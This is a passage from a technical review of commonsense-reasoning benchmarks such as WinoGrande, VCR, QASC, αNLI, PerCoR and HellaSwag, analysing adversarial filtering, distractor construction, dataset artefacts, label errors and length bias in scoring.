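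AFLite took about 70 rounds, or roughly 4,500 logistic regressions, to cut 47,000 questions to 12,282. The regressions are quick to train because the embeddings never change, whereas the filters for SWAG and HellaSwag had to retrain neural networks in every round. However, AFLite can find only patterns that a simple classifier can detect in one model's embeddings. Its scores also become less precise as the set shrinks, because fewer classifiers have not trained on a given question. When about 12,000 questions remain, only about 12 of the 64 classifiers have not.

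### What was left

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Written by crowd workers | 77,000 |
| Passed the workers' check | 53,000 |
| Left after training the embedding model | 47,000 |
| Left after AFLite | 12,282 |

Only 16% of the questions remained. Workers were paid 40 cents for each pair, and assuming three payments of 3 cents for checking each question, they earned about $22,000 in total. That is $1.80 per remaining question, compared with about 20 cents per item for SWAG. The researchers released about 31,000 of the deleted questions as extra training data.

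To measure the effect of the filter, Sakaguchi and colleagues reduced each embedding to a single number and compared the distribution for questions where the first option was correct with the distribution for those where the second was. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, fell from 2.53 to 0.12 after filtering. Deleting questions at random lowered it only to 2.51, and deleting pairs whose individual words were associated with one answer lowered it to 2.42, so most of the pattern was not in single words. But the researchers measured the divergence in the same embeddings that AFLite had used, so the result can't rule out patterns that a different model might find.

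RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on nearly 41,000 questions, including the deleted ones. Given only the words around the blank, it scored 50.0%, so local word associations no longer helped.

RoBERTa scored 74.7% when trained on 10,234 questions from the full training set, but did no better than chance when trained on the 9,248 training questions that had survived the filter. It must therefore have learned something from the deleted questions that also applied to the surviving ones. This could be common sense, which the model learned more easily from simple examples, or a pattern that AFLite had weakened but not eliminated.

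### Is matching sentiment a shortcut?

The researchers published examples of deleted and surviving twins. The table shortens four of them and gives the correct answer for each trigger word.

| Situation | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because of how he finds "them" | exciting: balls; dull: blocks | deleted |
| William can climb only beginners' walls and Jason climbs advanced ones, because of how strong "he" is | weak: William; strong: Jason | deleted |
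| Robert wakes at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, which affects how long "he" has to get ready for school | less: Robert; more: Samuel | kept |
| A baby bottle and a toy fall, and a child screams until "it" stops the crying | hungry: bottle; full: toy | kept |

A model can answer the deleted pairs by matching positive words with positive words and negative with negative. For example, the monkey loves the balls and "exciting" is positive, so the model can pick the balls. Sakaguchi and colleagues consider this an artefact of their collection. Pairing each sentence with a twin does not prevent it, because changing the trigger word changes both the sentiment and the answer.

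However, the match is also part of the correct reasoning. Animals play with things they find exciting, and weak climbers stay on easy walls. Someone who knows this will choose the same answers as a program that only compares sentiment. A test maker could distinguish the two by adding sentences in which matching fails, such as one where the monkey ignores the balls *although* he finds them exciting. This would make the shortcut unreliable without removing the knowledge from the test. AFLite instead deletes the questions where the shortcut works, which also removes some of the relevant common sense.

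The surviving examples also contain associations. "Hungry" suggests a bottle more than a toy, so a model could answer that question in much the same way as the one about lions and predators. The question about waking up is better, because the model has to compare two times and work out what the difference means.

### The theory behind the filter

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave AFLite a mathematical justification. Let S be a set of items, Φ the embedding and M a type of classifier, such as logistic regression. Choose a random part T of the set, always of the same size, train a classifier on the rest and measure its accuracy on T. The average accuracy over all possible choices of T is the representation bias:

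$$R(\Phi, S, M) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\text{accuracy on } T \text{ after training on } S \setminus T\big]$$

An ideal filter would find the subset of at least a minimum size with the lowest representation bias. That is impossible in practice because a set of 47,000 items has too many subsets to try. Even calculating R exactly for one subset would mean training a classifier for every possible T.

The calculation becomes manageable because accuracy on T is itself an average over items. Changing the order of the two averages gives

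$$R(\Phi, S, M) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} s(i)$$

where s(i) is the probability that a classifier that did not train on item i predicts it correctly. AFLite's score is an estimate of s(i) from 64 random splits.

For example, four items with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 have a representation bias of 0.65. Deleting the first would lower it to about 0.57 if the other scores stayed the same, but they usually change because the classifiers lose a training example. AFLite does not account for this change when it chooses what to delete. It recalculates the scores afterwards. It is therefore a greedy method, which takes the step that looks best each time and may miss the best overall subset.

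Despite its name, representation bias includes accuracy that a simple classifier gets from knowledge as well as from artefacts. If an embedding encoded perfect knowledge of trophies and suitcases, the classifier could use it to answer every question about them correctly, and all of that accuracy would count as bias.

Le Bras and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data where they knew which cues were artefacts. The points lay in concentric circles, so a classifier needed a curved boundary to separate the two classes. The researchers gave 75% of the points extra numbers that revealed their class. When the classes were most widely separated, filtering reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, while the accuracy of a classifier that could draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. When the classes were least separated, the curved-boundary classifier's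 accuracy fell by 13 percentage points, perhaps because it too had been using the extra numbers.

### Filtering natural language inference

The researchers also applied AFLite to SNLI, the collection of premises and hypotheses in which Gururangan and colleagues had found artefacts. The table compares the full set with a random subset and a filtered subset, each with 92,000 training items, about a sixth of the original.

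| | Full set | Random subset | Filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains only about four points of RoBERTa's 30-point loss. Repeated filtering lowered RoBERTa's score more than a single pass with one model, which left it at 72.1%. The hypothesis-only score fell by almost 24 points but stayed well above a third, the chance level for three equally common labels. Some of that excess may arise because the filtered set contains many more neutral items than contradictions.

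People's accuracy fell by ten points, so the filter had also made the items less clear. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may delete items that are easy for legitimate reasons. One deleted item asks whether "A man smiles" follows from a description of a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand. It does, and recognising that is part of the task. An item that AFLite kept asks whether a man speaking at a podium is giving a speech. Its official label is neutral, though many people would say yes.

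Questions with doubtful labels can survive the filter because classifiers tend not to predict those labels. A classifier trained on mostly sensible labels will predict the sensible answer, which counts as an error if the official label is different. The question then gets a low predictability score and stays in the set. If 2% of the original labels were wrong, and the filter kept all of those questions but only a quarter of the whole set, 8% of the remaining labels would be wrong.

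Filtering could still be worthwhile if it produced better training data. To test this, the researchers trained RoBERTa on a larger filtered set of 182,000 SNLI items and tested it on four other collections. HANS contains pairs that share many words although the premise does not entail the hypothesis. For instance, a judge thanking a lawyer does not mean that the lawyer thanked the judge. Adversarial NLI has three rounds of items that people wrote to fool models, and the researchers trained RoBERTa further on each round before testing it on that round. The table shows some of the results.

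| Test | Trained on all 550,000 items | Trained on 182,000 filtered items |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared words | 88.4% | 94.1% |
| HANS, hypothesis copied from part of the premise | 28.2% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 48.3% | 49.1% |
| NLI Diagnostics, world knowledge and common sense | 51.8% | 53.9% |
| NLI Diagnostics, who did what to whom | 72.6% | 69.9% |
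| Stress tests, irrelevant additions | 73.5% | 72.0% |

The largest gains were on HANS, which tests for shortcuts based on shared words. The filter had removed many items whose premise and hypothesis shared many words, so RoBERTa had fewer chances to learn that overlap means entailment. The gains elsewhere were mostly small, and some scores fell. Le Bras and colleagues write that filtered training matched or exceeded full training on HANS, the diagnostics and the stress tests, allowing for variation between runs. But the score on items about who did what to whom fell by 2.7 points, which is more than that variation. On world knowledge and common sense, training on a random subset of the same size gave the best score, 56.4%.

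### Scoring twins together

AFLite scores questions one at a time, so it can delete one twin and keep the other. About a third of WinoGrande's surviving questions lost their twin this way. Any cue in the options or in the words that both sentences share cancels out across a complete pair, but it can raise accuracy on a question without its twin.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, found a sign of this in the development set. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the whole set but only 71.5% on the 568 questions whose twin was also in the set, which implies about 84% on the other 699. The researchers suggest that the questions without twins are easier and may contain artefacts.

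One proposed scoring method gives a point only when a model gets both twins right, which lowers the expected score from random guessing from 50% to 25%. RoBERTa scored 58.5% by this measure. In 74 of the 284 pairs, it got one twin right and the other wrong, so it had probably not understood what the trigger word changed.

They also removed words that a person would need to answer the question. One version left out the two nouns, turning the trophy sentence into "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Another kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The table gives the percentage of pairs that RoBERTa got entirely right after training on WinoGrande.

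| Input | Winograd Schema Challenge | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 79.4% | 58.5% |
| Without the two nouns | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 33.9% | 22.3% |

Accuracy on the incomplete sentences was much closer to chance for WinoGrande, and Elazar and colleagues think AFLite is probably the reason. Without the nouns, accuracy was six points above chance, which is only slightly more than luck could explain with 284 pairs. The crowd workers' questions therefore had fewer detectable artefacts than the experts', although the researchers point out that AFLite does not show how many remain.

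Their last experiment tested models that had not been trained on WinoGrande. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the trigger word, so a model had to choose between "the trophy is too large" and "the trophy is too small". The best of six models got both sentences right in 20.8% of the WinoGrande pairs, which is below chance. A model can score this low by preferring one word regardless of the noun. If it always chooses "large", it gets half of the sentences right but no complete pairs.

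Elazar and colleagues concluded that models had gained most of their apparent common sense from WinoGrande's training questions. They argued that no training set could cover all the facts a person knows, and recommended using WinoGrande only for testing. Their conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2021, but later models do far better with little or no training on WinoGrande.

### Scores since then

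By late 2025, a model had reached the human score of 94.0%. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) gave several models the English test set with three solved examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 89.6% and GPT-5 83.5%. Claude was allowed to reason before answering, Gemini only briefly and GPT-5 not at all. Small models still scored much lower, with Llama 3.1 8B at 55.5%. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 81.5% for its largest model, tested without solved examples and before it was trained as an assistant. That is slightly more than RoBERTa scored in 2019 after training on 41,000 questions.

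Flawed questions limit what the highest scores can show. While translating the test into Estonian, Ojastu and colleagues found that 89 of its 1,767 questions, or 5%, were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Four open models averaged 56.5% on the flawed questions and 81.3% on questions that needed no correction or cultural adaptation. A model that answered every sound question correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 97.5%.

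Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, tested whether models could answer the same questions when they were reworded. They removed 82 of the 1,267 development questions, mostly for bad grammar or because word associations made the answer easy to guess, and rephrased the others so that the blank came last. All the models did worse on the rephrased questions. Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. Memorisation did not seem to be the cause, since models whose training data contained none of the questions also did worse. The researchers suspect that the models rely on artefacts and that AFLite's filtering may no longer work against large language models.

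The change in scoring could also explain the drop. In the original version, the evaluator fills the blank with each noun in turn and compares the probabilities of the words that follow, such as "is too large". Those words are the same for both options, so a common noun has no direct advantage. In the rephrased version, nothing follows the blank, so the evaluator compares the probabilities of the nouns. A model may then give "suitcase" a higher probability than "trophy" just because it is the more common word. Gevers and colleagues consider the new scoring a better measure of whether a model identifies what the blank refers to, and suggest that this could explain the drop. Since they changed the wording and the scoring together, their results can't show how much each contributed.

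## VCR, QASC, αNLI and PerCoR: wrong answers drawn from human writing

SWAG and HellaSwag took their distractors from a language model, so a later model could do well by recognising machine-written text. Four other tests use distractors written by people. If people write both the key and the distractors, a model should not be able to tell them apart by style. But people mostly write sensible things, so their distractors are more likely to be acceptable answers.

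### VCR: correct answers to other questions

VCR (Visual Commonsense Reasoning) has 290,000 questions about film stills. A model picks one of four answers to each question, then one of four rationales for the correct answer. Crowd workers wrote the questions, correct answers and rationales, but no distractors. Three of SWAG's makers and a colleague used correct answers to other questions as distractors, a method they called adversarial matching and described in *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018).

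It needs two models. The relevance model is a BERT trained to tell a question's real answer from a random one. The similarity model, trained on natural language inference, estimates the probability that one answer entails another, in whichever direction is more likely. For question qᵢ with key rᵢ, a candidate rⱼ from another question gets the weight

$$W_{i,j} = \log P_{rel}(q_i, r_j) + \lambda \log\big(1 - P_{sim}(r_i, r_j)\big)$$

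The first term rewards a candidate for fitting the question, and the second penalises it for meaning the same as the correct answer. The parameter λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the question is why Riley is riding a motorcycle in a hospital gown, and the correct answer is that she had to leave the hospital in a hurry. The candidates and probabilities below are invented.

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity | Weight, λ = 0.01 | Weight, λ = 0.1 |
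|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was rushing to get out of the hospital. | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.15 | −0.57 |
| She is late for her operation. | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.51 | −0.52 |
| She wants to taste the cake. | 0.02 | 0.01 | −3.91 | −3.91 |

With the smaller λ, the best candidate is a paraphrase of the key, so it is a false negative. With the larger λ, the operation is narrowly the best candidate. Raising λ makes a test easier for both people and models. The researchers had workers answer 100 questions at each of several settings and chose λ = 0.1 for answers and 0.01 for rationales, the settings at which people scored about 90%.

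An algorithm then gives each question one borrowed answer, using each answer once, to maximize the total weight. Three such rounds supply the three distractors. Later rounds also penalize similarity to the distractors a question already has, since otherwise the three might resemble one another and make the correct answer stand out.

### What using each answer four times guarantees

Each answer appears four times in the test, once as the key and three times as a distractor. If a word occurs in m correct answers, those answers appear 4m times and are the key m times, so an option with that word is correct 25% of the time. The same holds for length, grammar or any other property of an option's wording. Scoring each option separately by its wording therefore can't do better than chance.

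Comparing options could still help, because the calculation doesn't account for which answers appear together. Suppose all the answers were sorted by length and each question's wrong options were the three answers just shorter than its key, with the three shortest keys filling any gaps from the longest answers. Every answer would still be the key in one of its four appearances, but picking the longest option would be right on all but three questions. VCR's matching has no such rule about length. Mirrored pairs give a stronger guarantee, because rules that compare the options also fail on them.

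The borrowed answers are also altered. VCR's answers refer to people in the picture by tags such as "person1", so a program has to replace the tags when an answer moves to another picture. Only distractors go through this step, and the program often produces nonsense such as "person1 is kissing person1". The researchers relied on the relevance model to choose versions that made sense.

Neither weakness helped BERT much. Trained on the options alone, it scored 27.7% on VCR's test answers and 26.2% on the rationales. The researchers also ran it on the options of four visual tests whose distractors people had written. The table gives validation scores.

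| Test | Training questions | Chance level | BERT, options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVQA | 122,039 | 20% | 45.0% |
| MovieQA | 9,848 | 20% | 33.8% |
| PororoQA | 7,530 | 20% | 43.1% |
| TGIF-QA | 73,179 | 20% | 45.8% |
| VCR, answers | 212,923 | 25% | 27.6% |
| VCR, rationales | 212,923 | 25% | 26.3% |

The tests differ in subject and format, so the distractors may not explain the whole gap. But BERT had more training questions on VCR than on any of the other tests, which gave it more opportunity to learn VCR's patterns. When trained on only 9,848 VCR questions, it scored 25.5% on the answers.

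Adversarial matching doesn't remove cues that link an option to the question. Given the question and options but no picture, BERT scored 53.9% on answers and 64.5% on rationales. R2C, which the researchers designed for VCR, scored 67.3% on rationales with the picture, less than three points more. *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2022) describes an item where R2C chose a wrong rationale because it shared more words with the question and answer. Wang, You and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding ME?*, found that models with high VCR scores often failed related questions about the same scene and generally used the picture less than the text.

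### QASC: borrowed answers that BERT finds tempting

*QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to school science. Each of its 9,980 questions requires two facts. To answer what differential heating of air can be harnessed for, a model has to combine the fact that this heating produces wind with the fact that wind can produce electricity.

Crowd workers wrote each question with a key and three distractors. After training on these questions, and with the help of sentences from a search engine, BERT scored up to 86.4%. The researchers then expanded each question to eight options:

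1. Take the keys of the 300 questions least similar to this one, judging similarity by the facts behind the questions.
2. Keep those within two tokens of the key's length and within 50% of its length in characters.
3. Have a trained BERT score them and keep the 30 or so that it finds most plausible.
4. Train two more BERT models on questions with distractors drawn at random from this pool.
5. Rank the pool by how many of the two models prefer each distractor to the key, break ties by the size of the preference, and add the highest-ranked until there are eight options.

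Unlike SWAG's adversarial filtering, this procedure needs only a few training runs. The table shows BERT's accuracy on the development set with a simple search for relevant sentences and with a two-step search that uses the first results to look for a second fact.

| Options | Simple search | Two-step search |
|---|---|---|
| Four, written by workers | 78.2% | 86.4% |
| Eight, with random distractors from the pool | 74.9% | 83.3% |
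| Eight, with selected distractors | 61.7% | 72.9% |

Doubling the number of options halved the chance level but lowered BERT's accuracy by only about three points. Selecting the distractors instead of drawing them at random lowered it by another 13.2 points with the simple search and 10.4 with the two-step search. The random distractors had already passed the third step, so these figures measure only the effect of the last selection.

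A model may still be able to find the key from the options alone, although Khot and colleagues write that borrowing correct answers as distractors prevents this. Their procedure doesn't limit how often an answer serves as a distractor, and many questions keep distractors written by workers, which are never the key to any question. The mixture of borrowed and worker-written distractors can also be a clue. One question asks what forms caverns by dissolving limestone, and its key is "carbon dioxide in groundwater". The other options include oxygen in groundwater, magma in groundwater, something with a head, thorax and abdomen, and "At the peak of a mountain". Three of the eight options mention groundwater, so a guesser who chooses among those three has a one-in-three chance of being right, instead of one in eight.

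A simple model that looked for the odd one out scored 18.0% on the test set, where random guessing would score 12.5%. With 920 questions, the difference is too large to be luck, though the researchers regard the score as close to random.

They also checked whether any borrowed answers were correct. For the development and test sets, three workers marked every valid answer among the candidates, and any distractor marked by at least one worker was removed. They dropped a question if more than four distractors were valid or if the workers had not marked the key, which eliminated 20% of the questions in those sets. The remaining questions lost three or four of their roughly 29 candidates on average, even though the candidates came from dissimilar questions.

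The training questions did not get this check. If 11% of their candidates were also acceptable to at least one worker, a question with seven randomly chosen borrowed distractors would have a 56% chance of including at least one acceptable distractor. One worker's opinion is a loose standard, so the real share of flawed questions is probably lower, but selecting the most tempting distractors would raise it.

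### αNLI: filtering both options

αNLI, pronounced "alpha-NLI", asks for the more plausible explanation of what happened between two events. Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, give the example of Carl, who goes to a shop desperate for flour tortillas and leaves it very frustrated. The better explanation is that the shop had only corn tortillas, and the worse one is that the cashier was rude.

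The events come from the beginnings and endings of ROCStories, the story collection used for the Story Cloze Test. Workers wrote several plausible explanations for each pair of events, and other workers changed a few words in these explanations to make them implausible. In the training set, each pair has on average about four plausible explanations and nine implausible ones, which gives nearly 40 possible combinations of key and distractor.

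The filter could therefore replace the correct answer as well as the distractor. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers trained BERT on a random part of the items and applied it to the rest. If BERT scored the plausible explanation higher, the algorithm could substitute a pair with a smaller gap between their scores.

A parameter called the temperature set the probability of making each such change. In round i, counting from 0 to 49, it was

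$$t_i = 0.2 + \frac{0.8}{1 + e^{0.3(i - 37.5)}}$$

This gives about 1.0 at the start, still 0.98 halfway through and 0.22 in the last round. If BERT got 600 items right, the algorithm would change nearly all of them in an early round but only about 130 in the last. Large changes late in the process could create a new pattern for the next BERT to learn, so smaller ones help the filtering converge.

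Filtering lowered BERT's accuracy on αNLI from 88% to about 69%, while people scored 91.4%. Simple classifiers based on length, sentiment or average word vectors scored between 50% and 51%. BERT scored 59.5% when given only the two explanations, so about half of its advantage over chance did not depend on the events. Some of that half may come from knowledge of which events are common in stories. But the right and wrong explanations also came from different writing tasks, much as in Story Cloze 1.5. One group of workers explained a story, and the other changed an explanation to make it implausible. In VCR, the same task produced both the correct answers and the distractors, which probably helps to explain why the correct answer is harder to guess from the options alone.

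Bhagavatula and colleagues also had workers examine 1,000 of the distractors, and 22.2% made a coherent story. Some of these are still valid wrong answers, because the task in αNLI is only to choose the more plausible explanation. A rude cashier, for example, is a less likely cause of Carl's frustration than the missing tortillas. But the answer then depends on judging how plausible each story is. BERT scored 62.5% on the items with coherent distractors, compared with 73.6% when the distractor did not fit the first event and 69.0% when it did not fit the second.

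### Why harder distractors are more often correct

VCR's similarity penalty screens out borrowed answers that repeat or imply the key, but a distractor can differ in meaning from the key and still be right. One question asks what a teacher would do if she caught two students whispering. The key is that she would switch their seats. One distractor is that she would look concerned and ask what was funny, which many teachers would do. R2C gave the key a probability of 45% and this distractor 39%.

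As with HellaSwag's captions, selecting distractors that fool a model makes acceptable answers more common among the distractors. Suppose 5% of the candidates are acceptable answers, and a model prefers an acceptable candidate to the key half the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. Acceptable answers then make up 21% of the candidates that fool it. With a better model that prefers only 1% of the wrong candidates to the key, that share rises to 72%.

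Ma, Ilievski and colleagues ran into this problem in *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering* (2020), when they generated training questions from knowledge graphs, which are databases of short facts. They turned the fact that losing weight is for being healthier into a question whose correct answer was "being healthier". The distractors, "embedded software" and "buying things in store", came from other facts of the same kind. They wanted distractors to be informative (related to the question) and fair (reasonably easy to tell from the correct answer).

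They compared random distractors with three ways of making the questions harder. The first used distractors close in meaning to the key, and the second used distractors close in meaning to the question, both up to a limit meant to exclude paraphrases. The third kept the random distractors but used AFLite to delete the easy questions. One group of questions came from ATOMIC, a graph about events and how people react to them, and the other from a combination of graphs about general concepts. They trained RoBERTa on each set and tested it on αNLI, WinoGrande and three other commonsense tests without using those tests' training data. The table shows average accuracy over the five tests.

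| Distractors in the training questions | ATOMIC | Other graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.0% | 64.8% |
| Close to the key | 65.5% | 65.0% |
| Close to the question | 61.4% | 61.0% |
| Random, then AFLite | 59.1% | 63.2% |

Without training on any of these questions, RoBERTa averaged 56.6%, so all the sets helped. But distractors similar to the correct answer were no better on average than random ones, and the other two methods were worse. When the distractors are similar to the question, a model may learn to pick the option least like the question, which doesn't help on other tests.

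AFLite kept less than a fifth of the questions, so the smaller training sets may explain part of its poor result, although the researchers trained for five passes instead of one to compensate. They inspected the surviving questions and found many with distractors that were also correct. A knowledge graph leaves out most true facts, so a program can easily treat a correct answer as wrong. AFLite tends to keep questions with this error, as it did with doubtful labels in SNLI.

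Random selection doesn't prevent the problem either. Ma and colleagues judged all three options valid, including expressing boredom and checking the snow level, in one generated question that begins "A person can". They suggest combining random distractors with harder ones. Their accuracy figures concern training, where a false negative trains a model on a wrong label, so they don't prove that harder distractors make worse tests. The finding that AFLite favoured unfair questions applies more directly to tests.

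### PerCoR: tuning the distractors until a model fails

PerCoR is a Persian test of 106,000 unfinished passages, each with four possible continuations. Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues (*PERCOR*, 2025) took the passages from more than 40 websites and split them after conjunctions such as "on the other hand". The distractors are real continuations of other passages.

The method measures how similar two texts are by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Let xᵢ represent the unfinished passage, yᵢ its key, zᵢ the passage and key together, and yⱼ a candidate. The candidate's score is

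$$s_j^i = \alpha \cos(x_i, y_j) + \beta \cos(y_i, y_j) + (1-\alpha-\beta)\cos(z_i, y_j)$$

This formula rewards similarity to the key, whereas VCR's penalises it. To limit the risk of false negatives, the method draws three distractors at random from the 20 highest-scoring candidates.

The researchers chose the α and β values that gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the lowest accuracy. In each of 30 trials, they built a provisional test with one pair of values and measured the model's accuracy on it. The first ten trials used random values, and a search algorithm then chose values based on the earlier results. The lowest accuracy came in trial 20. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini's accuracy only to set the two weights, not to select individual distractors.

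They also replaced the distractors in HellaSwag's validation set with real endings from other items. An easier version skipped the three highest-scoring candidates and drew from the next 20, while a harder one drew from the top ten. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, lost 5 to 7 points on the easier version and 14 to 16 on the harder one. On samples of 200 items, people scored 90% on the original, 89.5% on the easier version and 83% on the harder one.

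Alikhani and colleagues conclude that the models had partly relied on the style of HellaSwag's machine-written endings. That is plausible, but the new distractors may also be harder because they are closer in meaning to the correct answer, and the drop in accuracy is consistent with both explanations. Humans also scored lower on the harder version, which suggests that some of its highest-ranked candidates were acceptable endings.

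PerCoR has doubtful items too. One passage explains that business closures reduced tax revenue and breaks off at "On the other hand". The answer marked correct is that wealth tax's share of revenue rose. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead chose a continuation in which rising costs and fears of higher taxes push businesses towards closure. The researchers call this choice plausible in context but count it as wrong because it moves away from tax revenue.

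Other distractors fail for reasons that have little to do with common sense. One passage says that Earth can support life and that "in the past, Mars also" probably did something, which the answer has to supply. A distractor about the design of a computer mouse is off topic, and one that begins "is now dry" does not fit the grammar.

OpenAI's o3 scored 92.18% on PerCoR and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.17%, while people scored 89% by majority vote. The researchers caution that their method makes questions harder but does not guarantee quality, and that people may still need to remove ambiguous or unsolvable questions. They considered several rounds of human checks, like those used for HellaSwag, but these would have taken much more work.

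## HellaSwag and PIQA re-examined in 2025 and 2026

HellaSwag's rounds of human checks showed that people could pick out the right ending, but not that the endings were well written. In 2023 Edwin Chen examined 300 items and estimated that 36% of the test contained errors. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) used a language model to inspect all 10,042 items of the validation set, which many people use for testing because the test set was never released. They posted the paper in April 2025 and later revised it and renamed it *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* They argue that HellaSwag lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the ability it is meant to measure. Their main evidence is that models usually give the same answer when the context is missing.

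### Errors in the options

One of the validation items has the label "Roof shingle removal" and the context "A man is sitting on a roof. He".

| Ending | Status |
|---|---|
| is ripping level tiles off. | distractor |
| is holding a Rubik's cube. | distractor |
| starts pulling up roofing on a roof. | key |
| is using wrap to wrap a pair of skis. | distractor |

The key is clumsy, and the ending about tiles describes almost the same action.

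For the revised paper, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash annotated every item for language errors, coherence and ethical problems, and for whether any other option fitted as well as the best one. The instructions included the option marked as correct, so the model's judgement did not depend on solving the item.

| Problem | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Language errors in at least one distractor | 68.6% |
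| Language errors in the key | 24.1% |
| At least one implausible distractor | 85.1% |
| More than one correct option | 8.0% |

The first two figures overstate the difference between distractors and keys, because each item has three distractors and only one key. If every option independently had a 24.1% chance of containing an error, 56% of items would have at least one faulty distractor. The actual figure of 68.6% implies an error rate of about 32% per distractor, or more if errors tend to occur in the same items.

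Language models assign lower probability to text with errors, so errors can steer a model away from a distractor or from the key. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, scored 62% overall, 65% on items with language errors in a distractor (which implies about 55% on items without such errors), and 52% on items with errors in the key.

Two people annotated 100 items to check Gemini's labels. On language errors in distractors, Gemini's labels matched theirs on 72% and 69% of items, and the two people matched each other on 73%. On implausible distractors, its labels matched one person's on 79% of items and the other's on 47%, while the two people matched each other on only 40%, which is worse than chance. The 85.1% figure for implausible distractors therefore depends heavily on who judges them. The lists of equally good options hardly overlapped, even between the two people, so the 8.0% figure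 for those options is also very uncertain.

The first version of the paper used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and different instructions. Claude found several correct options in 21.1% of items, and language errors in 39.4% of the distractor sets and 6.1% of the keys. The rates vary with the annotator and the instructions, but both models found more errors in the distractors than in the keys, even allowing for the fact that each item has three distractors and one key.

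### Removing the context

Chizhov and colleagues tested ten models, eight with one to two billion parameters and two with 32 billion. They removed the label and the context but kept any opening words of the final sentence, such as "He" in the roofing item. In another version, they replaced the context with "Lorem ipsum". They used likelihood scoring for all ten models, based on the average log-probability per token, and also had the two large ones pick an option by number from a list.

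On average, 68% of the answers stayed the same without the context, and the filler text gave similar results. For Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 62% with the context and 47% without it, the answers divided as follows:

| With context | Without context | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 43% |
| Right | Wrong | 19% |
| Wrong | Right | 4% |
| Wrong | Wrong, same distractor | 26% |
| Wrong | Wrong, different distractor | 7% |

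The first and fourth rows add up to 69% agreement. If the two sets of answers were independent, agreement would be much lower:

1. Both answers would be right on 0.62 × 0.47 = 29% of items.
2. Both would be wrong on 0.38 × 0.53 = 20% of items. If the model chose evenly among the three distractors, it would pick the same one a third of the time, which adds 7%.
3. The total would be about 36%.

All ten models also got the same 18% of items, about 1,800, right without the context. If their successes had been independent, they would have shared only about four. Most of the clues are therefore not specific to one model, although models trained on similar text may also prefer the same sentences.

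### What agreement shows

A model that uses the context can still show high agreement. A model with perfect understanding would get every item right with the context, so its two answers would match only on the items it also got right without it, and agreement would equal answer-only accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B came fairly close to this when it picked from a list. It scored 92% with the context and 70% without, and its two answers agreed on 70% of items, nearly all of them answered correctly.

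The share of errors that the context corrects is a better indication of how much a model uses it. With the same scoring method, adding the context corrected just over a third of the errors that Llama 3.2 1B had made without it and about two-thirds of those made by OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model also had higher answer-only accuracy, 65% against 47%.

Chizhov and colleagues found that the context is not decisive in about 68% of HellaSwag cases, so a right answer is often weak evidence that the model connected the ending with the situation. They conclude that HellaSwag cannot accurately measure common sense. That goes somewhat too far, because a model may use the context on an item that it could also have solved without it.

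Contamination could also make answers agree, since a model trained on the test might have memorised the correct answers and recognise them without the context. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because many wrong answers also stay the same, and memorising the correct ones would not produce that. For three of the small models, including Pythia 1B, the unchanged wrong answers outnumber the unchanged right ones. The researchers also looked for validation items with near-duplicates in HellaSwag's training set. The items on which a model's answers agreed were not significantly closer to such duplicates than the rest.

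These checks do not rule out a milder effect. The correct WikiHow endings are sentences from published articles, so a model may have been trained on the articles but not on HellaSwag. It could then assign those endings a higher probability than the ones GPT generated for the test.

### Longer endings score higher

Likelihood scoring also makes the result depend on the length of the options. Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the correct option was the longest and 59% of the time otherwise. Adding up log-probabilities favours short endings, but averaging them can favour long ones, because later tokens are easier to predict than the first few.

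In an invented example, the first token of each ending has a log-probability of −6 and every later token −2.

| | 5 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −14 | −44 |
| Average per token | −2.8 | −2.2 |

The total favours the short ending and the average favours the long one, although neither ending fits the context better.

The average per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. As EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* explains, two models that give every text the same probability can therefore get different scores. Dividing by the number of bytes avoids that problem, but Chizhov and colleagues found that scores per byte also rose with length on HellaSwag.

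Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, also found that dividing by length often overcorrects. His alternative calculates each option's probability from an explicit assumption about how likely each answer length is. It needs no extra model runs and reduced length bias on the tests he tried.

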